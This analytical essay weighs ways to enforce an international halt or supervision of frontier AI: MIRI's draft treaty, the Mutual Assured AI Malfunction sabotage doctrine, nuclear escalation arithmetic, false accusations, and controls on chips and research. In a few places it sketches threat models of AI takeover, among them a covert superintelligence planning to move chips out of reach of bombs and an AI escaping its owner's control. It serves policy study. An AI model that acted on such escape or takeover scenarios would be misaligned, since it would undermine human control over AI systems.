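The best-known version of this idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME. He called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, quotes the line and sets out two assumptions behind it, that states can detect progress towards smarter-than-human AI while they can still interrupt it, and that interrupting it would prevent that AI. Abecassis also co-wrote the MIRI draft, which turned the idea into a treaty article.

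The threat is meant for rulers who don't believe the warnings about AI but don't want to lose a data centre. Scher and colleagues want the threat in writing, though similar treaties often leave it unstated. A ruler who has read it is less likely to assume that nobody will act. The draft can also list what attackers may not do.

The argument holds even if the probability of catastrophe is low. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, far more than a raid on a data centre would cause. But the argument holds only if the raid works and doesn't start a larger war. If the violator has copied the weights elsewhere, or has found a method that needs few chips, bombing the data centre achieves little.

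International law is a serious obstacle to a military strike. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers accept a strike to stop an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept one against a computer system that might become dangerous next year. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Members of an AI agreement could promise not to object to such strikes against each other, but that promise wouldn't bind a country that had never joined. The Security Council could authorise force, except against its five permanent members, who could veto it.

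Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments' view of sabotage to change. They argue that an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right about the long run, but the first violator will probably say that its data centre is for medical research, and many governments will want to believe it.

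### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an alternative to a voluntary pause, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could work without a treaty. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, first through covert interference in training runs, then through physical attacks if necessary. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

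The name imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten revenge for an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to wreck a project before it produces anything. Hendrycks and Khoja say it therefore doesn't matter if the victim can't work out who wrecked its project. They hope this deterrence would last for some years, until states have inspections they can rely on.

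For MAIM to work, rivals must see the project in time, recognise when to act, be able to stop it, and survive the retaliation, and critics doubt each of these conditions.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that a state could hide its AI work underground or spread it over many sites. Even when a data centre is in plain view, rival states may not be able to tell how dangerous the AI inside is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's big data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that most AI companies protect their secrets poorly from foreign spies. They agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but blame this on the race to superintelligence rather than on their plan for surviving it.

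Other states would also have no obvious moment to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems design their successors without people. Abecassis objects that the last stage could then take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and so far nobody has tested that threat by taking down the US power grid.

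A safe-AI agreement would solve much of this problem. Everyone would know the limit, whether 10²⁴ FLOP or the ceiling under Plan A, and inspectors would measure compliance. The limit would also come well before automated research. That would give other states more time to respond, but it would make a breach look less dangerous and so weaken the case for bombing the violator.

Sabotage may not be enough to stop a project either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that the threat of sabotage also gives a state little reason to give up its AI project, because a state that carries on and is sabotaged loses only what it would have lost by giving up.

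In the earlier example, a ruler who was caught lost 5, and an 80% chance of detection deterred everyone. If a ruler who is caught loses only some chips, worth 0.5, the same chance of detection won't deter anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe below about 7%. To deter a ruler who thought AI was perfectly safe, the chance of detection would have to be above 95%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A violator would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which would leave less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning and small act of sabotage, its rivals would at least know its intentions before escalating. This argument is reasonable for a race that lasts years but less convincing for a breakout that might last four months.

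Retaliation is the hardest problem, and both sides cite the same evidence about it. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons as evidence that vague threats work. Wildeford and Delaney say the US made such a threat in its 2018 nuclear policy review, and cite it as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. Both are right, which is a problem for MAIM, because if vague nuclear threats have deterred attacks on the power grid, they could also deter attacks on a data centre.

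Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. That approach conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying easy to wreck. A country that could ride out an attack would feel safer and might be less inclined to strike first. But if it later broke a safe-AI agreement, the same preparations would make it harder to stop. Resilience also does nothing about an AI that its owner can't control.

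### When the violator has nuclear weapons

Suppose an American president renounces the agreement, expels the Chinese inspectors and starts using 50 million chips. The draft clearly allows China to skip the milder steps, because this is an emergency. Waiting five days for an explanation would be foolish, since the chips could complete about eight runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. But the only quick responses are sabotage and attack, and the target is in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

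A Chinese leader would have to compare two dangers. Let q be the chance that the American project, left alone, ends in disaster for China, either because the US dominates it or because the AI escapes control. Let s be the chance that a strike stops the project. If nuclear war would be as bad as that disaster, then striking makes sense only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below:

s × q / (1 − q + s × q)

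If q is 20% and s is 50%, the limit is about 11%. Hardened sites lower s, and uncertain evidence lowers q because the project may be less advanced than it looks.

| Chance of disaster if nobody acts | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war if the strike works half the time | If hardened sites cut that to one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% |

A Chinese leader might well put the chance of nuclear war after bombing American soil above 11%. The American president can make the same calculation and conclude that China is bluffing. Wildeford and Delaney add that the US might mistake a genuine Chinese threat for a bluff, which could be even more dangerous, because China would then have to carry out the threat or back down.

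The table also shows why the threat is weakest at the start of a breakout, when the chance of disaster may look like 10% or 20%. Hardly any leader would risk nuclear war over that. By the time the chance looks like 80%, the US may have finished its training, copied the weights to a bunker or built AI good enough to defend the sites. If a violator moves in small steps, its rival may never have a clear moment to strike.

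The violator can discourage an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of promising massive retaliation, hardening data centres and hiding progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. A member that took these steps could be preparing to leave the agreement.

A dispute over a violation might also coincide with other disputes. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the AI race will intensify amid the wider rivalry between the US and China. During a crisis over Taiwan, an attack on a data centre could look like the start of a war.

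Of the responses that could still work, covert sabotage is the most promising, because it can begin before the breakout is complete and lets both governments avoid a public confrontation. If it delayed the project by a few months, other pressures would have time to take effect, including opposition inside the violator's country. Even the violator's allies would have reason to join in, because they too would be in danger if the violator lost control of the AI. The chip switches and foreign data centres in Plan A could also help, but only if both governments had set them up beforehand.

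China could steal the model instead. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to. One defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might prevent American domination, but a second government would then have a dangerous model.

The most credible threat may be that China would restart its own programme, because it would want to do that anyway. This threat would deter a president who hoped for a long monopoly, but not one who expected to win quickly with several times as many chips as China. Carrying it out would also end the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

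Other states have few good options, so the violator needs a way to back down. The draft provides one by requiring attacks to end once the chips are under control, whoever is in power, because a president who expects to lose power anyway has less reason to stop.

### When the violator depends on imported chips

A small state that buys all its chips abroad is in a much weaker position. If it hid the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips from inspectors, it could pass the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. But it would need almost eight years to build superintelligence, assuming that would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods and that methods become three times as efficient each year.

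The milder responses therefore have time to work. Suppliers can withhold new chips and spare parts, and foreign cloud companies can close the violator's accounts. If most chips fail after about five years, the project might run out of working hardware before it finished. The US and China would both want to stop the project, and few small states could withstand pressure from both. An air strike, as a last resort, would carry little risk of nuclear retaliation unless a nuclear power was protecting the state.

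North Korea is an exception because it is poor and would have to smuggle in its chips, but has its own nuclear weapons. Cutting off its supply could work, since it can't make advanced AI chips, but attacking it would be almost as dangerous as attacking a great power.

Enforcement would therefore be least reliable against the countries that could build superintelligence soonest. Small states would notice that the rules were enforced mainly against them. They might still join, since they have the most to lose from a superpower's AI, but they would have reason to ask how the agreement would protect them from a superpower that broke the rules.

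### False alarms and pretexts

A government could also attack a project that broke no rule. The MIRI draft makes exceptions for some training runs above its limit, and satellite images don't show whether a run was approved. Power readings, missing chips and sudden construction can all have innocent causes.

In a hypothetical case, one of 50 countries with large data centres has a covert project. Each year, intelligence agencies have a 60% chance of identifying it and a 2% chance of wrongly accusing each of the others. Over a hundred such years, they would make about 60 correct accusations and 98 false ones, so most of the accused would be innocent despite the low error rate for each country.

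If governments acted only when two independent kinds of evidence agreed, each with those error rates, they would make 36 correct accusations and about two false ones. They would also miss more real projects, so one source might be enough for a warning or an inspection, but force should require two. Two agencies that rely on the same defector would count as one source because their evidence isn't independent.

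Fear of a rival's AI progress makes states more likely to misjudge it. In a RAND commentary, Rehman and colleagues warn that states might attack prematurely, based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger and add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models, which gives such a government a motive to treat weak evidence as proof.

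Someone could also fake the evidence. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's code and communications, which would make attacks hard to attribute. A third party could sabotage an American data centre and make it look as if China had done it. It might also plant records of a training run that never happened, hoping that one side would bomb the other.

Deliberate misuse may be harder to prevent than honest error. A government that wanted a war for other reasons could accuse its enemy of hiding chips and present the invasion as a Protective Action. Scher and colleagues anticipate this by banning annexation and regime change, requiring attackers to state their targets publicly, and letting any member complain of misuse. These rules would make a false claim easier to expose, especially if the attacker hit barracks and ministries instead of data centres.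 But the Council's review begins only after the attack. The US invaded Iraq in 2003 despite the inspectors' findings, and a later review in which it held a veto would hardly have deterred it.

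## Which terms would make one violator less dangerous?

If other states don't notice a violator in time, or don't dare to stop it, the harm it could do depends on the AI, chips and factories that the agreement has left in the world. Supporters of an agreement disagree about this, and the release of Plan A started a long argument among them.

### Supervise, halt or dismantle?

Plan A would let AI advance under supervision, so that compliant countries stay ahead of any covert project. The MIRI draft would halt progress and keep existing chips under guard. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of its scenario, one participant proposed going further and dismantling the chip industry. The US, China and their allies would destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. They would also disperse the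 engineers who know how to build those machines. The participant expects that if the deal later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild all this and train frontier models again, which would leave time to negotiate another deal.

| If one state cheats and nobody stops it | Supervised progress | Halt | Dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could resist it | Countries with advanced AI and far more chips | Countries with old models and many chips | Countries with old models and few chips |
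| What it could copy | Every published method | Whatever its spies could steal | Very little |
| What it could take over | Huge data centres, robots and automated factories | Today's data centres | Few advanced chips or robots |
| How others could catch up | With AI and chips they already have | By restarting research on stored chips | By rebuilding the industry first |

Supporters of Plan A care most about who could resist a violator, because a hidden stock of chips gives less of an advantage if everyone else has advanced AI. The participant who proposed dismantling worries more about what the violator could take over. Under Plan A, a state that secretly built the smartest AI wouldn't need to build its own industry. Its AI could plan how to move a few percent of the declared chips out of reach of bombs, then use the robots and drones that already existed.

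They also make different assumptions about detection. The same participant puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at more than 70%, and expects that countries which had just blown up their own chip factories would bomb it. Another participant replied that governments that think AI is very dangerous would still have a motive to cheat. They would agree on a lower limit, but each could gain an advantage by going a little above it. The scenario predicts that supervised AI will make detection much easier. By 2040 in its story, lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy have made everyone confident that no covert project exists, though nobody has yet built tools that reliable.

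Plan A also depends on good AI being a good defence, which may not be true in every field. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that an engineered virus might spread before anyone could develop countermeasures, even with AI's help. A violator whose AI was a year behind everyone else's might still be able to release such a virus.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the risk depends on defence. Suppose that under a halt, a covert project has a 10% chance of building superintelligence, and an 80% chance of causing disaster if it succeeds, because nobody else has AI to resist with. The risk is 8%. Under Plan A, published methods might raise the project's chance of success to 20%, while the other countries' AI lowers the chance of disaster to 30%, for a risk of 6%. If their AI helps little and the chance of disaster is still 70%, the risk is 14%.

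This leaves out the danger from the supervised AI itself, which is MIRI's main objection to Plan A. A 5% chance of losing control of a declared system would raise Plan A's total risk from 6% to about 11%, and the halt would look better again.

Governments could measure some of this before choosing terms. They could give a small team a few thousand chips and every published method, and see how far it falls behind the frontier. They could also have AI systems with a lot of compute defend computer networks against a smarter system with very little. The results would only apply to AI similar to today's, but both sides mostly rely on intuition now.

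### How long could the agreement last?

All three designs get weaker as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. On the earlier guess of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, building superintelligence with the methods available at the start would take about 16 million H100s running for a year. The table shows how long it would take for methods to improve enough that far fewer chips could build it in a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Until 1,000 H100s are enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
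|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 53 years | 76 years |
| 1.5 times | 24 years | 34 years |
| 3 times | 9 years | 13 years |

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 advanced AI chips unmonitored. Once that many chips were enough to build dangerous AI, inspectors would have to find every rack of computers in the world, and anyone with half a million dollars might be the violator.

Ordinary computers would become a problem too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a later post on Scott Alexander's blog, reports the Plan A team's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. No government could do that secretly. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same model would need only about 0.02–0.04% of those devices five years later.

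An agreement can also fail early for political reasons. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, while the 2015 deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 26% chance of collapsing within ten years and 60% within thirty. This is partly why Plan A is meant to finish its work in about a decade.

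Supporters of a long halt are more hopeful about politics. The participant who wants to dismantle the chip industry notes that France and Germany have gone from enemies to close friends since the 1920s, and thinks the US and China might do the same in a century, which would make restarting AI much safer. Another participant argued that halting work on AI while chip factories keep growing would be a mistake, because if the deal broke down, there would be far more compute for the race that followed.

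A contributor to the scenario prefers a version between these, in which methods keep improving but governments severely limit the supply of chips, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limits on chips are easier to enforce than limits on research because factories are easier to monitor than ideas. But according to the table above, the later years would be dangerous unless the chip shortage also slowed research a great deal.

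### Restricting research

In the table, cutting the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times makes the agreement last almost three times as long, and few other terms could extend it as much.

The MIRI draft would restrict people as well as laboratories. Members and their citizens could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved to a non-member state to continue it would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling there. Auditors would work inside selected organisations and interview researchers. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, so that a rogue state would have to offer more to recruit them.

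As a precedent, a participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion notes that the US has restricted what experts may publish about sensitive military radar since the Second World War. The participant would require security clearances for advanced AI research, and would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

AI research is harder to control than a secret radar design, because a useful discovery may start as a few lines of code and a small experiment. Another participant imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a technique that makes its AI seem a little smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and is already dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and the US have copied the technique, and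 no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The participant doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than half.

Even halving the speed of progress would be worthwhile. If progress starts at threefold a year, it would slow to about 1.7-fold a year, and sixteen chips would become enough after 25 years instead of 13.

These restrictions would do considerable harm to science, because methods for training AI overlap with those used in statistics, biology and engineering, and a cautious regulator would stop some harmless work. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that anything less than full openness makes it harder to know whether people can trust the AI systems that may soon have great power over them. The staff member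 works on a more limited alternative, in which outside auditors examine AI companies from within.

Plan A would instead have companies publish their methods, which would also help covert projects. But another participant pointed out that secrecy has a similar weakness if both governments can see the secret work. Suppose a laboratory full of American and Chinese officials discovered how to build superintelligence with a few chips. Both governments would know the method, even though the public wouldn't, and either could use it without the other noticing.

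So neither approach deals well with a sudden breakthrough. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that such breakthroughs have rarely come from work using far less compute than the frontier, and that there is no clear reason to expect more of them under Plan A. That's reasonable evidence for a ten-year agreement but weaker evidence for a fifty-year one, because even a 2% chance of a breakthrough each year would compound to 64% over fifty years.

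### Rewards for members

To encourage countries to join, the MIRI draft would give members supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters. MIRI also wants rich members to help poorer ones with technology and costs, and expects the US and China to pay for much of the early monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no chips, and members might also ban imports of their AI services. Without such a ban, companies outside the agreement could undercut members' companies by spending less on safety, and members' companies would lobby their governments to leave.

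Plan A has more to offer, because its AI keeps getting better. *Introducing Plan A* promises other countries data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Members would also need to stay roughly level. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and China might reasonably feel that keeping the agreement had ruined it. Plan A would therefore keep AI-driven growth inside special economic zones that every party can monitor.

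Rewards work best when a cheat is likely to lose them. Suppose that in the earlier example of a ruler's bet, where domination was worth 10, membership is worth 2 and a cheat keeps it until caught. With a 60% chance of detection, the reward is enough to make even a ruler who thinks AI is perfectly safe comply, who would otherwise cheat. With a 40% chance of detection, the reward makes much less difference. The ruler still cheats if they put the chance of catastrophe below 4.8%, compared with 6.1% without the reward.

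The reward also has to reach the person who decides. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion objects that Plan A explains why the deal would be good for China, but not why it would be good for Xi Jinping and the people around him. Ordinary Chinese citizens would become much richer, while the leadership might lose power relative to them. Another participant answers that Chinese leaders would lose far more power if the US won the race. This is a good argument as long as the leaders believe they are losing the race.

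### Can the coalition succeed without everyone?

MIRI says a coalition can keep its advantage over a country that stays outside, as long as the members control the chips. According to MIRI, three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. To make its own AI chips, the outside country would have to replace that memory as well as TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Its existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. It could still improve its AI methods, but MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage that way.

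This argument is convincing for a small country. According to the post, partial membership is dangerous in other ways, since the most careful countries would slow down while the most reckless carried on. A few experts who moved abroad could speed up a small programme considerably, and a member could secretly move its forbidden research to a country without inspectors. But these problems are manageable if the outsiders have only a few thousand chips.

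China is a much harder case because it already makes AI chips. Huawei's output may be less than 4% of Nvidia's, but if Nvidia made 10 million H100e in a year, 4% would be 400,000, almost as many as the covert project in the Plan A story has. China would also be free to use its chips openly. If it could get enough memory chips, it could produce a dangerous stock of AI chips every year or two without importing any.

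China is trying to replace the imported machines too. Former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine there in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in an Economist article that the AI Futures Project's discussion quotes. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. Chip production takes thousands of steps, so the machine may take much longer to become useful. If China succeeds, the rest of the world will lose its best means of denying it chips.

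The coalition can therefore work without many countries, but it needs both China and the US, which has most of the world's chips. If both join, inspectors can count the chips leaving Huawei's suppliers as well as TSMC's, and a third country would have nowhere to buy them.

China may not want to join. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan estimates that the US leads in AI models by about eight months, and points out that China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. A confident Chinese government might see no need for such an intrusive deal. One of the plan's authors replied that the side falling behind usually wants a deal more, so if China caught up, the US might become the more eager side.

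The US could try to keep its lead while it negotiates. IFP recommends stricter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, along with talks with China about managing AI risks and preparing inspections. The controls would keep China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer, which would strengthen a later agreement. They would also support the Chinese complaint that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

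### Checks inside each state

A government that signed the agreement could also make it harder for its own leader to break it. It could require, say, five people, including a judge and someone from the opposition, to approve any training run above the limit before it starts. Inspectors could serve fixed terms, so that a president couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome report. The law could require company managers and officials to refuse an illegal order to train a model and to report it to parliament and the other signatories.

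If each of the five signatories had a 20% chance of refusing an illegal order, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one refused would be 67%. A ruler who filled the posts with loyalists might cut each signatory's chance of refusing to 2%, which would lower the combined chance to about 10%. The ruler could also replace anyone who refused and ask again the next day.

Reporting rules address a different problem, a leader who doesn't know what the government's own project is doing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers an American government programme to build AI with human-level general ability. Its first recommendation is that staff report important information upwards at regular intervals and when certain events occur. It also recommends that the government keep the option of abandoning rapid development if the evidence turns against it. Reporting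 rules could expose an agency that had started a forbidden project on its own, but they wouldn't stop a president who had ordered one.

In a democracy, the duty to refuse would at least give officials a legal reason to delay, and a court or newspaper might hear of the order in the meantime. The duty would be weaker in the US, where the president can pardon federal crimes and could promise to pardon anyone who obeyed. Plan A would also give Congress a say in how fast AI advances, which would make it harder to change policy secretly.

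A dictator would probably remove the checks on their own power but might keep the checks on everyone else. Dictators fear coups, so they would want to prevent a general or laboratory director from starting a training run alone. A rule that required approval from the army, the security service and the ruler's office would protect both the ruler and other countries from any one of them acting alone. It would not stop a run that the ruler wanted. Only foreign inspectors and locks with keys held abroad would help against that.

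In *Introducing Plan A*, governments hand final control of things like nuclear missiles to AI systems around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems are aligned. Elected leaders and dictators would still make ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse if one of them tried to launch the missiles for no reason. If the AI were aligned, this would be a stronger check than any human official. But this step comes at the end of the plan, after most of the opportunities to cheat.

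### Could the enforcers take over?

An organisation that can find every hidden chip and shut down every data centre could also rule the world. A dictator who seized it would not need a secret AI project. Even if no one seized it, the US and China could use it to keep all other countries weak.

A participant in the debate with the critic of the AI Futures Project's plan thinks almost any agreement short of a complete shutdown has the same problem: for every plan that handles AI safely and shares power, there is a similar plan that handles AI safely without sharing power, and the governments in charge would always prefer the second. Public pressure might stop them, but the participant is very pessimistic about that.

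The critic is particularly worried about surveillance, because once businesses, engineers and political candidates all rely on AI, a government with access to what goes through the data centres could read almost everything that matters. Plan A would guarantee that some AI services for consumers kept no records, but only on the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee would cover the equivalent of up to 100 million, and as many as 100 billion would have no guarantee. The critic found no mechanism to make governments keep even these promises. A Plan A co-author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that governments could also break privacy promises under the alternatives.

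*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing AI chips with addictive medicines such as Xanax. American drug factories register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies prove that their stocks are secure, and each sale goes into a database. These rules annoy doctors and patients but haven't produced a dictatorship. By the post's estimate, similar rules for chips would raise prices by perhaps a few percent and move the industry from around the 50th percentile of regulation to around the 95th. The post adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to check the identity and security of certain customers, and that hardly anyone noticed.

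The comparison to a Xanax factory works well for counting chips but less well for the rest of Plan A, because a Xanax factory doesn't process its customers' private conversations and no foreign government can switch it off. AI companies do already read some conversations, which is the post's partial answer to the privacy concern. For example, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. But a government that can read every conversation is more dangerous than a company that can read some of them.

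The post also acknowledges that Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is a drawback. A less idealistic government might adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish methods, which is meant to compensate for it. The post predicts that if governments kept both, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. No single company or ruler could then easily control everyone's access to AI.

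Plan A also avoids creating a world regulator. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing. A dictator would have no central office to capture, but other countries couldn't rely on a violator's own regulator. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* treats access to information as a separate set of decisions, such as who may see the methods, who gets live access to data centres, and how soon others learn about a training run. Those decisions would determine whether the public or only the two governments could notice an abuse.

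### Dividing the off-switch

A multi-sovereign agreement would divide power between an international body and its member states. The body would supervise most of the world's advanced chips in a few remote sites, and could use the best AI only for limited purposes such as safety research and defence. It could punish violations by restricting access to AI or compute. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could use a separate off-switch without the body's consent. If the wrong people took control of the body, states with strong armed forces could still destroy the sites. The model for the body's government is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, whose executive could act quickly but needed the consent of national ministers for some decisions.

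The size of the minority matters a lot. Suppose there are ten members, and in a given dispute each has a 5% chance of wanting to use the switch without good reason. If there is a real violator, each has only a 50% chance of acting, because the violator may threaten or bribe it. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows.

| Members needed, out of ten | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of shutting down a real violator |
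|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 6 | Below 0.001% | 38% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

In this example, requiring three of the ten members to agree before using the switch is a good compromise. Letting any one state use it alone is too dangerous, because one mistaken ruler in ten would be enough to trigger it, just as one is enough to break the agreement. Requiring a majority would let most violators escape.

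Real states don't decide independently, though, and three close allies could act as a bloc and threaten to shut down everyone else's AI during a trade dispute. The US and China would probably object to giving smaller countries this power. The switch also wouldn't work on chips the body had never found, and a state that seized a site might be able to disable it. Dividing the power makes capture less likely, but it depends on the same chip locks and inspections as the other designs.

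### What if the US and China disagree?

The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan calls it half a deal because it has no procedure for settling disputes between the American and Chinese governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it's fine. The US president phones Xi, they yell and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US accepts one too.

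Countries usually sign agreements so that they don't have to settle every dispute by a contest of strength. The critic gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose procedures were supposed to produce different results from such a contest. A government that gave its rival the power to destroy much of its economy would want to know what steps must come before anyone uses that power. The critic suspects that these steps were left out because they are so difficult to agree on. Any tie-breaker that suited the US would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

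A co-author replied that the team had discussed how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The co-author thought that even a loose deal with open research and mutual threats would be better than the present race. The critic answered that leaders in Washington and Beijing would refuse to sign something so loose. Both may be right, since a deal could be better than a race and still be too vague for anyone to accept.

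The two governments could settle some disputes in advance. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" AI development. IFP tried to turn this vague request into a rule under which experts would decide beforehand which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. If the two governments agreed on the thresholds, they would have less to argue about on the phone, although they could still disagree about whether a company had crossed one.

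The agreement would also need a default rule for new techniques, because nobody can list them all beforehand. It could suspend a disputed technique for 90 days while both sides tested it. That would prevent a dangerous method from spreading during the argument, which is what happened in the story of the Indian company. But the country that was behind could delay its rival by disputing every new technique, so the agreement might need to limit how many suspensions each side could request a year.
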